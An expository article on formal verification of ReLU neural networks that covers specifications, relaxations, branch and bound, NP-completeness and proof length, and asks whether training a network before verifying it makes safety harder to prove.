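# Training a neural network first and verifying it afterwards: whether the separation makes safety harder to prove

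## What it means to prove something about a trained network

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. Usually, engineers first train a network to fit data, and someone looks for a proof afterwards if a mistake would be serious enough to justify the effort. A smaller line of research changes the training itself to make a proof easier to find. Both approaches share a vocabulary drawn from machine learning and the verification of ordinary software.

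### Networks and training

Most of the literature deals with feed-forward ReLU networks, which Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of provable robustness, define in a few lines. Such a network is a function f that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another, such as a score for each class. The numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant to each sum, and replaces any negative result with zero. That last operation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With z₀ as the input, layer k computes

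zₖ = ReLU(Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

where the matrix Wₖ holds the weights and the vector bₖ the constants. The final layer leaves out the ReLU, and in a classifier the class with the highest score is the prediction. The weights and constants together are the network's parameters, θ for short. Each entry of zₖ is the output of one neuron, which is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" when the ReLU returns zero. As long as no neuron switches, the whole network is an ordinary linear function, and verifiers rely heavily on that.

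Training picks the parameters. Given examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and a loss L that grows as the output moves away from the right answer, a training algorithm adjusts θ in small steps to lower the average

(1/n) · Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The sum covers a finite list of examples, so it has no term for the inputs between them, and one rare, bad error barely changes it. Testing the network on a second set of examples has the same limitation. It measures average-case performance, as Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) observe in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, but doesn't establish how badly the network can perform in the worst case.

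### Specifications

A proof needs a precise statement to prove, and for most tasks no full statement exists. Nobody can define mathematically what makes a picture a picture of a cat, Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out, and that is why people train a network for the job in the first place. What they can write down is some property that any acceptable network should have. A specification is a property of this form:

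for every x: if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds

The precondition P defines a set of inputs, and the postcondition Q is the condition their outputs must satisfy. An input that meets P but whose output violates Q is a counterexample, and a single counterexample proves that the network violates the specification.

The property that researchers study most is local robustness. Take an input x₀ and a distance ε, the perturbation radius. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

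for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i: argmaxⱼ f(x)ⱼ = argmaxⱼ f(x₀)ⱼ

Local robustness means that the predicted class stays the same however the pixels change, as long as each changes by at most ε. The property can be stated without knowledge of the subject matter, so it applies to any classifier. Ordinary networks easily violate it. Kohli and colleagues show a photograph of a sloth that a network classified correctly with over 99% confidence. When each pixel was changed by at most 0.0078 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the network classified the image as a race car, again with over 99% confidence. Local robustness is still a modest requirement, since it covers only small changes to one image and does not require the original prediction to be right.

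Other specifications have nothing to do with small perturbations. The standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, and engineers built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small networks. Each network takes five measurements (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The lowest score wins. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties for these networks, and property 3 runs as follows:

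- P: the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, with a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (almost directly towards the aircraft). The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more.
- Q: "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

At those speeds the two aircraft are less than a second apart, ignoring altitude. The property covers a continuous range of such encounters and rules out one dangerous answer, whereas local robustness would only require the answer to stay the same.

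### Why tests and attacks cannot prove a specification

A test runs the network on one input. An attack is a test that starts from an input in the allowed set and follows the gradient of the loss towards inputs on which the network does worse. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Tests and attacks can refute a specification by finding a counterexample, but they can't prove one, because the set is too large to exhaust. An image from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. With 256 grey levels and a perturbation radius of 0.1, each pixel can take at least 26 values, so the box around one digit holds at least 26⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10¹¹⁰⁹. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient for the same reason.

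A failed attack does not prove that a network has no counterexample, even if the attack is strong. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *SoundnessBench* by training 26 small networks, some with only ten inputs, to contain counterexamples that are hard to find. They used a loss in two parts. One part pushed the network to misclassify a chosen point inside the box around an example. The other was adversarial training, which trains on the worst altered inputs that an attack can find, and it made the network behave well on the rest of the box. They then discarded every planted counterexample that they could find using PGD, with 1,000 random restarts and 5,000 steps, or AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks. This left 206. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the planted points lay on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest correctly classified input, inside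 boxes of radius 0.5 and 0.2. Because they planted these errors on purpose, the experiment gives no estimate of how often normal training leaves one behind.

### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to prove or disprove that the network meets the specification for the whole set of inputs at once. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2025) treats it as a function that returns 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for no conclusion. A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it always reaches a conclusion given enough time.

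Soundness and completeness are each easy to get alone. A program that always returns 0 is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) remarks that a program that runs an attack and reports "true" whenever the attack fails will never miss a true property, but such a program is not sound. Useful tools are sound, whether or not they are complete. Li and colleagues note that when a sound but incomplete verifier fails to prove robustness, either the network is not robust there or the method was too loose to show that it is, and the user cannot tell which from the failure alone.

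The looseness comes from relaxation. Finding the exact set of outputs that a network can produce from a box of inputs takes a lot of computation, so verifiers compute a simpler set that is certain to contain it. If everything in the larger set satisfies Q, so does every real output. The relaxation that needs the least computation, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. Tighter relaxations enclose each ReLU between straight lines.

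Interval bounds can fail to prove a true specification even for a network with two neurons. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), let x range from −1 to 1, and let the specification be f(x) ≤ 1.5. The specification is true because f(x) is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 on this range. But interval bounds treat the two neurons separately. Each neuron can reach 1, so the upper bound on their sum is 2 and the proof fails, even though no input brings both neurons to 1.

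Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the problem. Both neurons in the example are unstable, meaning each is on for some inputs in the set and off for others. If the first neuron is on, then x is at least 0, so the second neuron outputs zero and the upper limit on the sum falls to 1. If the first neuron is off, then x is at most 0, the first neuron outputs zero, and the limit is again 1. The specification holds in both cases, so it holds for the whole input set.

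In general, the verifier keeps a list of unresolved cases. It takes one, looks for a counterexample, and stops with a refutation if it finds one. Otherwise it computes a bound. For local robustness, this is a lower bound on the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. If the bound is positive, the case is resolved. If not, the verifier splits the case in two, typically on another unstable neuron, and adds both halves to the list. The property is proved when the list is empty. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, stress that the number of cases is finite, whereas testing checks one input at a time and never runs out of inputs. Once every neuron is fixed on or off, the network is linear and the case can be solved exactly, so branch and bound can be complete.

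A finite search can still be too large to finish. Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good bounds close most branches early, but the search can still take too long, so users set a time limit. De Palma and Urban observe that this makes even complete verifiers incomplete in practice.

### The two-stage pipeline

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual workflow, which separates training from proof. Engineers first train the network and freeze its parameters. They then export it to ONNX, a common file format for networks, write the specification in a separate file in a query language called VNN-LIB, and pass both files to a verifier.

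The specification file normally describes only the shapes of the inputs and outputs and the constraints on them, so the same file works with any network of the right shape. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defends this as a deliberate choice, because it lets people verify the same network file they deploy and saves them from rewriting the query after each new export. It also means the parameters reach the verifier as constants, so the verifier cannot change a weight, even if a tiny change to it would turn an impossible proof into an easy one.

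A run ends in one of three ways:

- **Proved:** no input satisfies P and breaks Q.
- **Refuted:** the verifier returns a counterexample.
- **Undecided:** the time runs out, or the method gives up.

Anyone can check a refutation by running the network on the counterexample. A report of "proved" takes more trust, partly because verifiers can have bugs. When Zhou and colleagues tested four leading verifiers on problems with planted counterexamples, three of them, including an older version of one tool, reported proofs of false properties. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors in two of the tools to a shared library that mishandled one type of layer, and the library's developers fixed it. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition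 (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

A proof may also fail to cover the deployed network because of rounding. Verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, but deployed networks round at every step, and the result can depend on the order of operations. In standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0 when computed from left to right and 1 when the subtraction is done first. Szász and colleagues used such effects to build networks that pass verification and then misbehave on particular hardware or software. This problem limits proofs about any network, however it was produced, so it isn't an argument for or against verifying after training.

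### Three kinds of accuracy

Researchers summarise robustness results over a test set with three percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack-tested accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a given attack finds no counterexample within the perturbation radius. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier proves locally robust. The true robust accuracy, which researchers usually cannot compute, lies between the last two because attacks overestimate it and sound verifiers underestimate it. What counts as provable, and therefore certified accuracy, depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network.

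The gap between attack-tested and certified accuracy can be very large. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a network adversarially on MNIST using PGD. At a perturbation radius of 0.1, its clean accuracy was 99.47% and its attack-tested accuracy was 98.97%. They put its certified accuracy at about zero because a leading verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, neither proved nor refuted robustness for any of the first ten. Judging by the attacks, the network is probably robust on nearly all of these images, but the verifier did not prove it.

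A faster verifier might supply the missing proofs. Verifiers have improved a great deal, although Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that hard properties often still cannot be verified with a reasonable amount of computation. The difficulty may instead lie in the parameters, which the training algorithm set without taking into account how long a proof would be or whether one could be found in practice. Does fixing the parameters before anyone considers a proof make safety harder to prove in a way that better verifiers cannot overcome?

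## Why ordinary training gives no reason to expect provable parameters

The case against training first and verifying afterwards starts from what the training loss measures. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The training loss depends only on the network's outputs at the sampled inputs x₁, …, xₙ.
2. A specification covers every input in a set, and training samples almost none of them.
3. Whether a verifier finds a proof depends on the parameters θ as well as on the function they compute.
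4. So nothing in the loss favours parameters for which a verifier can find a proof.

Premises 1 and 2 follow from the definitions of the loss and of a specification. For the same reasons, Cordeiro and colleagues call robustness a property that networks "cannot learn from data alone".

Premise 3 is less obvious. Two networks with identical outputs can differ in how hard they are to verify, even though a specification covers only inputs and outputs. An example with two neurons is enough to show this.

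### One function, two networks

Let x range from −1 to 1, and let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.4

where two separate neurons compute the two ReLU terms. The terms always cancel, so f(x) is 0.4 everywhere and the specification f(x) ≥ 0 is true. Whether a verifier can prove it depends on the method:

- Interval bounds give each neuron a range from 0 to 1. The lowest possible output is then 0 − 1 + 0.4 = −0.6, and the proof fails.
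- The triangle relaxation encloses each ReLU between max(0, x) below and the straight line (x + 1)/2 above. The worst case is x = 0, where the relaxation allows 0 for the first neuron and 0.5 for the second. The lower bound is −0.1, and the proof narrowly fails.
- Splitting on the sign of x succeeds. If x ≥ 0, both neurons equal x and cancel. If x ≤ 0, both are zero. The lower bound is 0.4 in each case.

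The split works in one step only if the verifier tracks x as a symbol, so that x − x becomes 0. With plain intervals, the half from 0 to 1 still gives −0.6, and the verifier would have to cut that half further, though three equal pieces would be enough.

A second network ignores its input and outputs the constant 0.4. Its output matches the first network's on every input, so the two have the same loss on any dataset. Interval bounds prove the specification for the constant network immediately.

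A verifier that merged identical neurons before computing any bounds would do just as well on the first network, because the output weights 1 and −1 would add up to 0 and leave only the constant. Simplifying a network before verifying it is an established idea, and *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) proposes it as a way to help existing tools with large networks. Premise 3 is therefore a claim about parameters and a verifier together.

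*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a similar pair of ReLU networks that both exactly compute a less trivial function. The function equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 for larger x. On inputs from 0 to 1, interval bounds give the correct output range, 0 to 1, for one network and 0 to 1.5 for the other.

They also prove that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function to within δ and has interval bounds within δ of the function's true range on every box in the region. So if a complete verifier can prove, with some margin, that a trained network is robust, there is another network with almost the same outputs that interval bounds, the relaxation that takes the least computation, are enough to prove robust. Baader and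 colleagues do not show how to train that second network or how large it has to be.

### Rewriting a network to make it harder to verify

The effect also shows up on standard benchmarks. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, built a tool called ReluSplitter that rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons. It looks for a neuron that is on for every input in the set. Suppose the weighted sum z going into that neuron always lies between 3 and 7. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, say 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three:

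a = ReLU(z − 4.5)
b = ReLU(4.5 − z)
m = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

If z is above 4.5, b is zero, and if z is below 4.5, a is zero. In both cases m = ReLU(z), so the replacement computes exactly what the old neuron did. But a and b are both unstable, because z can fall on either side of 4.5. In Li and Nguyen's small worked example, one such replacement raises the number of unstable neurons from 2 to 4 and the number of on/off combinations from 4 to 16.

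They tested four verifiers on problems that each verifier had originally solved within one or two minutes, and rewrote only the first ReLU layer. Rewriting also makes a network bigger, which by itself slows verification, so they built control networks with the same added neurons but no added instability. The table shows how much longer the rewritten network took to verify than the control, as a multiple of the original time. A value of 1 means that the instability added as much time as the original problem took.

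| Verifier | ACAS Xu, mean | ACAS Xu, median | MNIST, mean | MNIST, median | MNIST, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 0.06 | 0.02 | 11.54 | 0.02 | 148.69 |
| Marabou | 1.59 | 0.32 | 5.82 | 0.73 | 19.26 |
| NeuralSAT | 0.72 | 0.09 | 5.28 | 0.25 | 65.04 |
| nnenum | 0.31 | 0.04 | 5.91 | 3.01 | 52.93 |

The means are much higher than the medians, so a minority of problems account for most of the slowdown. Li and Nguyen attribute this to the many trivial problems, whose run times were mostly spent loading software and files. Harder problems tended to slow down more. On two benchmarks of convolutional networks, 55 rewritten problems ran out of time, and only 7 of them were solved when the limit was raised to 20 minutes. Ladner and colleagues record that the annual verification competition included a ReluSplitter benchmark in 2026.

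This is good evidence for premise 3, because the function and the loss stayed fixed while verification time sometimes grew more than a hundredfold. But Li and Nguyen added the unstable neurons deliberately, so it is not evidence that ordinary training produces networks like these. The slowdown also depends on the verifier. The best tool on ACAS Xu barely slowed down, and a verifier written to recognise the pattern could undo the change, because a and b are never on together.

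### Why a proof may be missing

When a verifier fails to prove a specification, the specification may be false for that network. If it is, better verification can only find a counterexample sooner, and getting a proof requires changing the parameters or accepting a weaker specification.

Or the specification may be true but have no short proof of the kind that the verifier produces. The two-neuron example becomes such a case if the network has 20 inputs, each between −1 and 1 and each with its own pair of cancelling neurons. The output is still always 0.4. Under the triangle relaxation, every pair that the verifier has not yet split lowers the bound by 0.5, so even one unsplit pair leaves it at −0.1. The verifier therefore has to split on the sign of all 20 inputs in every branch, whatever order it uses, which makes 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. But a proof that can include statements of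 the form "these two neurons are equal" needs only 20 of them.

In other networks a short proof exists, although finding it takes a lot of computation. Checking 40 neurons for identical pairs is easy, but in a trained network the useful relations may link many neurons in different layers, and the number of candidates grows very quickly. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes one way to search for them. A general-purpose optimisation solver, with branching switched off, generates extra constraints that relate several neurons, and a faster verifier then uses these constraints. They tightened the bounds considerably, even for networks that the solver could not verify alone.

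Premises 1 and 2 explain only why a specification may be false. Premise 3 is needed to explain how a network can behave well and still be hard to verify, as seems to be true of the adversarially trained MNIST network in CTBENCH.

### Earlier versions of the argument

The advice to plan for a proof while building something is older than neural network verification. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Edsger Dijkstra (1972) told programmers not to write a program first and prove it correct afterwards, because the proof would then only add to their work. Instead, they should "let correctness proof and program grow hand in hand" by asking what a convincing proof would look like and then writing a program to fit it. Part of his reasoning is close to premise 3. He said that programs for the same task, with the same mathematical content, can differ enormously in how manageable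 they are for a human mind. A year earlier, in a paper quoted by *Correct by construction* (2018), he had warned that programmers who treat correctness as an afterthought could expect "severe troubles".

The comparison with neural networks is imperfect because Dijkstra's programmers choose each line for a reason, and so already have much of the proof in their heads, while gradient descent provides no such reasons for the parameters it produces. Dijkstra also wanted programmers to write only manageable programs, and he assured them that these were enough for many realistic tasks. Nobody can assume the same about networks, because allowing only provable parameters might exclude the most accurate ones.

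In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017), Cheng, Diehl and colleagues trained several networks on the same data to suggest manoeuvres for automated highway driving, using 84 inputs such as the car's own speed and the state of nearby vehicles. The safety requirement was that a network should never suggest a large leftward velocity when another vehicle was on the left. They checked that the training data contained no such manoeuvre, then used a verifier to compute the largest leftward velocity that each network could suggest in that situation. For the five networks where the computation finished, this maximum ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second, and not every network met the safety requirement, even though the training data contained no violations of it.

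There was only one network of each size, so the comparison can't show how much of the variation in verification time came from training. Size alone did not determine the time, since the 4×20 network took 549 seconds and the larger 4×25 network took 28. Cheng and colleagues suggested training on known safety rules as well as on data.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed verification in 2018 as one of several ways to obtain worst-case guarantees for powerful AI systems. The two obstacles he saw were the need to write a specification and the complexity of the model. Specification seemed to him more like a deal-breaker, although he sketched some ways round it. He was more hopeful about complexity, but his hope depended on combining training with verification. He wrote that verification was "not clearly doomed" if developers were free to train the model to make verification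 easier and only wanted to certify some "easy" property that the model satisfied with slack.

Later statements mostly concern whether trained networks satisfy their specifications. Kohli and colleagues, writing for DeepMind in 2019, said that machine learning systems "are not robust by default" and called for training algorithms that fit both the data and a list of specifications. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, observe that verification is only effective if the network satisfies the property, which ordinary training often fails to ensure. They add a penalty to the loss for the worst violation that an attack can find in the specified region. This makes the network more likely to satisfy the property, but it does not directly favour provable parameters, because an attack gives no information about the length of a proof.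 Albarghouthi comes closer to premise 3, saying that verifying larger networks with constraint solvers requires both better solvers and networks that are easier to verify, for example because they have fewer ReLUs.

### Whether training favours provable parameters anyway

The four-step argument supports only the claim that there is no reason to expect provable parameters, not the stronger claim that there is reason to expect unprovable ones. Many settings of θ can reach the same low loss, and the one training ends at depends on the starting point, the step size, the order of the examples and any penalty added to the loss. If these factors happen to steer training towards provable networks, the argument is still correct about the loss but matters little in practice.

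Weight decay is a common way to make training favour simple solutions. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, so the quantity being minimised no longer depends on outputs alone and premise 1 fails. Suppose that every training target is 0.4 and that the penalty applies only to the weights. Weight decay would then gradually shrink the weights of the two cancelling neurons towards zero. Interval bounds would prove f(x) ≥ 0 once the product of each neuron's input and output weights fell below 0.4.

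Gradient descent can have a similar tendency without any penalty. Earlier theory covers networks whose outputs simply scale when all their parameters do, including two-layer ReLU networks. Label the two classes yᵢ = 1 and yᵢ = −1. Once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly, continued training with the usual classification losses moves the direction of θ towards a point that meets the first-order conditions for this problem:

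minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for all i

The theory assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For a linear classifier, gradient flow moves the boundary between the classes towards the position farthest from the examples. If the same were true of neural networks, ordinary training would tend to produce robust networks with wide safety margins, which make proofs easier.

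*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that gradient training can fail to find a robust two-layer ReLU network even when one exists. The examples are vectors of length √d in d dimensions, nearly at right angles to each other. The paper first constructs a robust network by giving each example its own neuron, which is on for that example and off for all the others. Changing this network's answer on any example takes a perturbation of order √d, comparable to the distance between examples. But when the number of examples grows in proportion to d and the classes are reasonably balanced, a perturbation whose size stays bounded as d grows is enough to flip the answer of any network that satisfies the first-order conditions for margin maximization. A single vector, a scaled sum of the training examples with signs given by their classes,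 does this for every example when added to those of one class and subtracted from those of the other.

In this setting, there is reason to expect ordinary training to miss a robust network even though one exists. The proof requires that there be fewer examples than dimensions, or at least that few examples lie exactly at the margin. In experiments, the same perturbation also changed almost all the labels when there were far more examples than dimensions.

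Other results are more favourable. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites a proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds robust networks when the data form clusters and the network uses a modified ReLU. The paper studies a network with two neurons and two training examples, at −1 and 1. Gradient descent moves the decision boundary towards 0, the most robust position, but after t steps its distance from 0 is proportional to 1/ln t for almost every starting point. Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Even when training tends towards the right network, it may not get close to it in a reasonable time.

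The theoretical results are mixed and depend on the data and the architecture. They also cover only whether networks are robust, and a robust network may still lack a short proof of its robustness.

Christiano's condition about slack suggests another reply. Ordinary networks might satisfy some undemanding specifications by a wide margin, and then a loose bound is good enough. In the two-neuron example, raising the constant from 0.4 to 0.6 lets the triangle relaxation succeed without splitting, and raising it to 1 lets interval bounds succeed. In a practical case from Cheng and colleagues, the verifier ran out of time on their largest network before it found the maximum leftward velocity, but it proved in about three hours that the velocity never exceeded 3 metres per second.

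How widely this reply applies depends on the specification and the size of the network. Each additional cancelling pair loosens the triangle relaxation's bound by another 0.5, so the slack has to grow as well. One could define an easy property as one that a network with random parameters would usually have. Local robustness does not seem to meet this definition. Vardi and colleagues cite several proofs that small perturbations can fool various kinds of random ReLU networks, although they caution that trained networks are not random. A generous limit on an output is a better candidate.

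A more practical objection is that specifications often arrive after training, so the original training could not have targeted them. An accident may reveal an unforeseen hazard, a regulator may introduce a new rule, or a company may buy a network that it had no part in training. The argument still holds, but it is less useful as advice. Developers could still favour features that shorten many different proofs, such as a small number of unstable neurons. That would help prove later specifications that the network happens to satisfy, but developers would have to retrain it to meet the others.

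### What an inherent cost would be

A drawback of separating training from verification is inherent only if it meets two conditions. First, no feasible verifier, present or future, could remove it while the parameters stay fixed. Second, some feasible way of joining the stages would avoid it without an equal loss elsewhere, such as in accuracy. A drawback that fails the first condition comes from the limits of present tools. One that fails only the second comes from the difficulty of the task itself, not from the separation.

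A false specification passes the first test, since no sound verifier can prove it. The two-neuron example fails because a verifier can merge the neurons, and ReluSplitter's replacements probably fail too. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves limits on interval analysis, but other verifiers may not share them. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but that result concerns the worst case, and ordinary training may or may not produce networks close to it.

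On the second test, the theorem by Baader and colleagues is encouraging because it guarantees that networks with tight interval bounds exist. However, *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) proves that constructing them is hard in general, whatever relaxation is used, even when starting from a robust network. This too is a worst-case result, and training might do better on real tasks, but it means that combining training and verification could move the difficulty from verification to training.

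Joint training also has to compute bounds repeatedly, may reduce accuracy, and can tie a network to one verifier and one specification. A mistake in the specification does more harm when it shapes the parameters than when it only affects the final check. Cordeiro and colleagues add that, in published work, the property a training method optimises has differed from the property a verifier checks, even for simple robustness. A network can then do well on its training objective and still fail verification.

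However, joining the stages does not weaken the proofs. A verifier's soundness does not depend on how the parameters were chosen, whereas a test becomes worthless if the network is trained on its questions. If the verifier has a bug, training against it could drift towards networks for which it wrongly reports a proof, so an independent verifier would be safer for the final check.

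## How hard it is to verify a network that is already fixed

When the parameters are fixed, a verifier has to determine whether any allowed input breaks the specification. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear conditions on inputs and outputs. Katz and colleagues published the first proof in 2017, and later papers often cite it to explain why verification is slow. The theorem also implies that some safe networks probably have no short proof of safety, whatever method the verifier uses.

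### The theorem

A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that someone can check quickly. Here "short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time are polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has ruled out such an algorithm, but most computer scientists expect that none exists. This conjecture is written P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms.

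An instance of the verification problem has three parts:

- a ReLU network f with rational weights
- a list of linear inequalities that describes the allowed inputs
- a list of linear inequalities that describes a violation at the outputs

Each query checks whether some input x satisfies a first list of constraints while the output f(x) satisfies a second. For local robustness, the first list confines x to a box around an image, and the second requires a rival class to score at least as high as the correct one. A classifier with ten classes needs nine such queries, one for each rival class.

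To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate, since running the network is enough to check it. Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that this argument does not rule out networks whose only counterexamples have too many digits to serve as short certificates. Their certificate was instead a list of which neurons are on and which are off. Given that list, the problem becomes a set of linear inequalities, which linear programming solves in polynomial time. Their extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), showed that the same reasoning also closes the gap in the original argument, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of polynomial length.

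The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. A network with k ReLUs has at most 2ᵏ on/off lists, so if k stays below a fixed limit, trying every list takes polynomial time, even if the rest of the network grows.

### Turning a formula into a network

The other half of the theorem is a translation from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange give a version that needs only one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, let each input xᵢ range from 0 to 1 and define

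f(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ)

Here sⱼ adds up the three entries of clause j. A variable contributes xᵢ and a negated variable contributes 1 − xᵢ.

The first sum is largest when every input is 0 or 1, because each bracket equals the distance of xᵢ from ½, which reaches its maximum of ½ only at the two ends. The second sum contains a penalty for each clause, which is 0 if at least one of the clause's three entries is 1, and 1 if all three are 0. The output therefore never exceeds n/2, and it equals n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So the specification "f(x) < n/2 for every x in the box" holds if and only if the formula cannot be satisfied.

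Take Sälzer and Lange's example, with the variables renamed:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

The formula has four variables and three clauses, so the network has 2 × 4 + 3 = 11 hidden neurons and the specification is f(x) < 2. The table shows how the network processes three inputs.

| Input (A, B, C, D) | First sum | s₁, s₂, s₃ | Total penalty | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
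| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1, 3, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 0 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |

The third input is a counterexample to the specification. It also solves the formula, with A true and the other variables false. A verifier that could quickly decide this specification for every such network would also quickly decide whether each 3-SAT formula has a solution.

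The second row shows why the first sum matters. Inputs of ½ pay no clause penalty, even though "half true" is not a legal assignment. Katz and colleagues had tried to exclude such inputs with a different pair of neurons,

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a small ε, requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that every x from 0 to 1 passes this test. With all inputs at ½, every clause would count as true, and the network would have a "counterexample" even for a formula with no solution. Katz and colleagues fixed this part of the proof in a later version. The theorem itself was never in serious doubt.

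### Short refutations and long proofs

Deciding whether a fixed network is safe is coNP-complete. The class coNP consists of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates, and for an unsafe network that certificate is a counterexample. The result does not guarantee a short certificate for a safe network. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) points out that complete verifiers such as αβ-CROWN and Marabou answer this same question.

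A small safe network shows the asymmetry. Three variables allow eight different clauses, one for each pattern of negations. If a formula contains all eight, every assignment violates exactly one of them. The corresponding network has 14 hidden neurons, and its output never exceeds 0.5, well below the limit of 1.5. One way to prove this is to check all eight assignments. With n variables, that method takes 2ⁿ checks. Many formulas allow a much shorter proof, but no known method provides one in every case.

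Complexity theory extends this to proof systems in general. A proof system is any format for proofs in which a polynomial-time algorithm can check each proof, every true claim has a proof, and no false claim does. Examples include the trees that branch and bound produces and formal proofs in a proof assistant such as Lean. If some proof system had a polynomial-length proof for every safe network, those proofs would serve as certificates, and safety would be in NP. Because safety is coNP-complete, all of coNP would then be in NP and the two classes would be equal, which most researchers expect is false. Unless NP equals coNP, every proof system has safe networks whose shortest proofs grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network.

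If the classes differ, no fixed set of sound rules gives short proofs for all safe networks. Any single safe network can still be proved safe in some system, because somebody could always add its safety as an axiom.

Even when a short proof exists, it can be hard to find. The same is true of refutations, which are always short but which no known algorithm finds in polynomial time in the worst case. Resolution is a simple proof system for logical formulas. In 2019, Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved that finding a resolution proof is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), even if the proof may be polynomially longer than the shortest one. If NP equaled coNP but P were smaller, every safe network would have a short proof, but no polynomial-time algorithm would find one in every case.

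A verifier with better search can overcome the difficulty of finding a proof, at least for some networks, but it cannot shorten the shortest proof in a given proof system. A new system with other kinds of proof steps might allow shorter proofs for one family of networks, but it would have its own hard cases.

### Approximate answers and smaller networks

Many verifiers compute a radius within which they can guarantee robustness and accept that the true radius may be larger. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that even getting close to the true radius can be hard. When the size of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one for every network with n neurons, unless P = NP. For 10,000 neurons ln n is about 9, although the theorem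 describes how the factor grows and doesn't give its exact value for any one size. An algorithm may still do far better on most networks.

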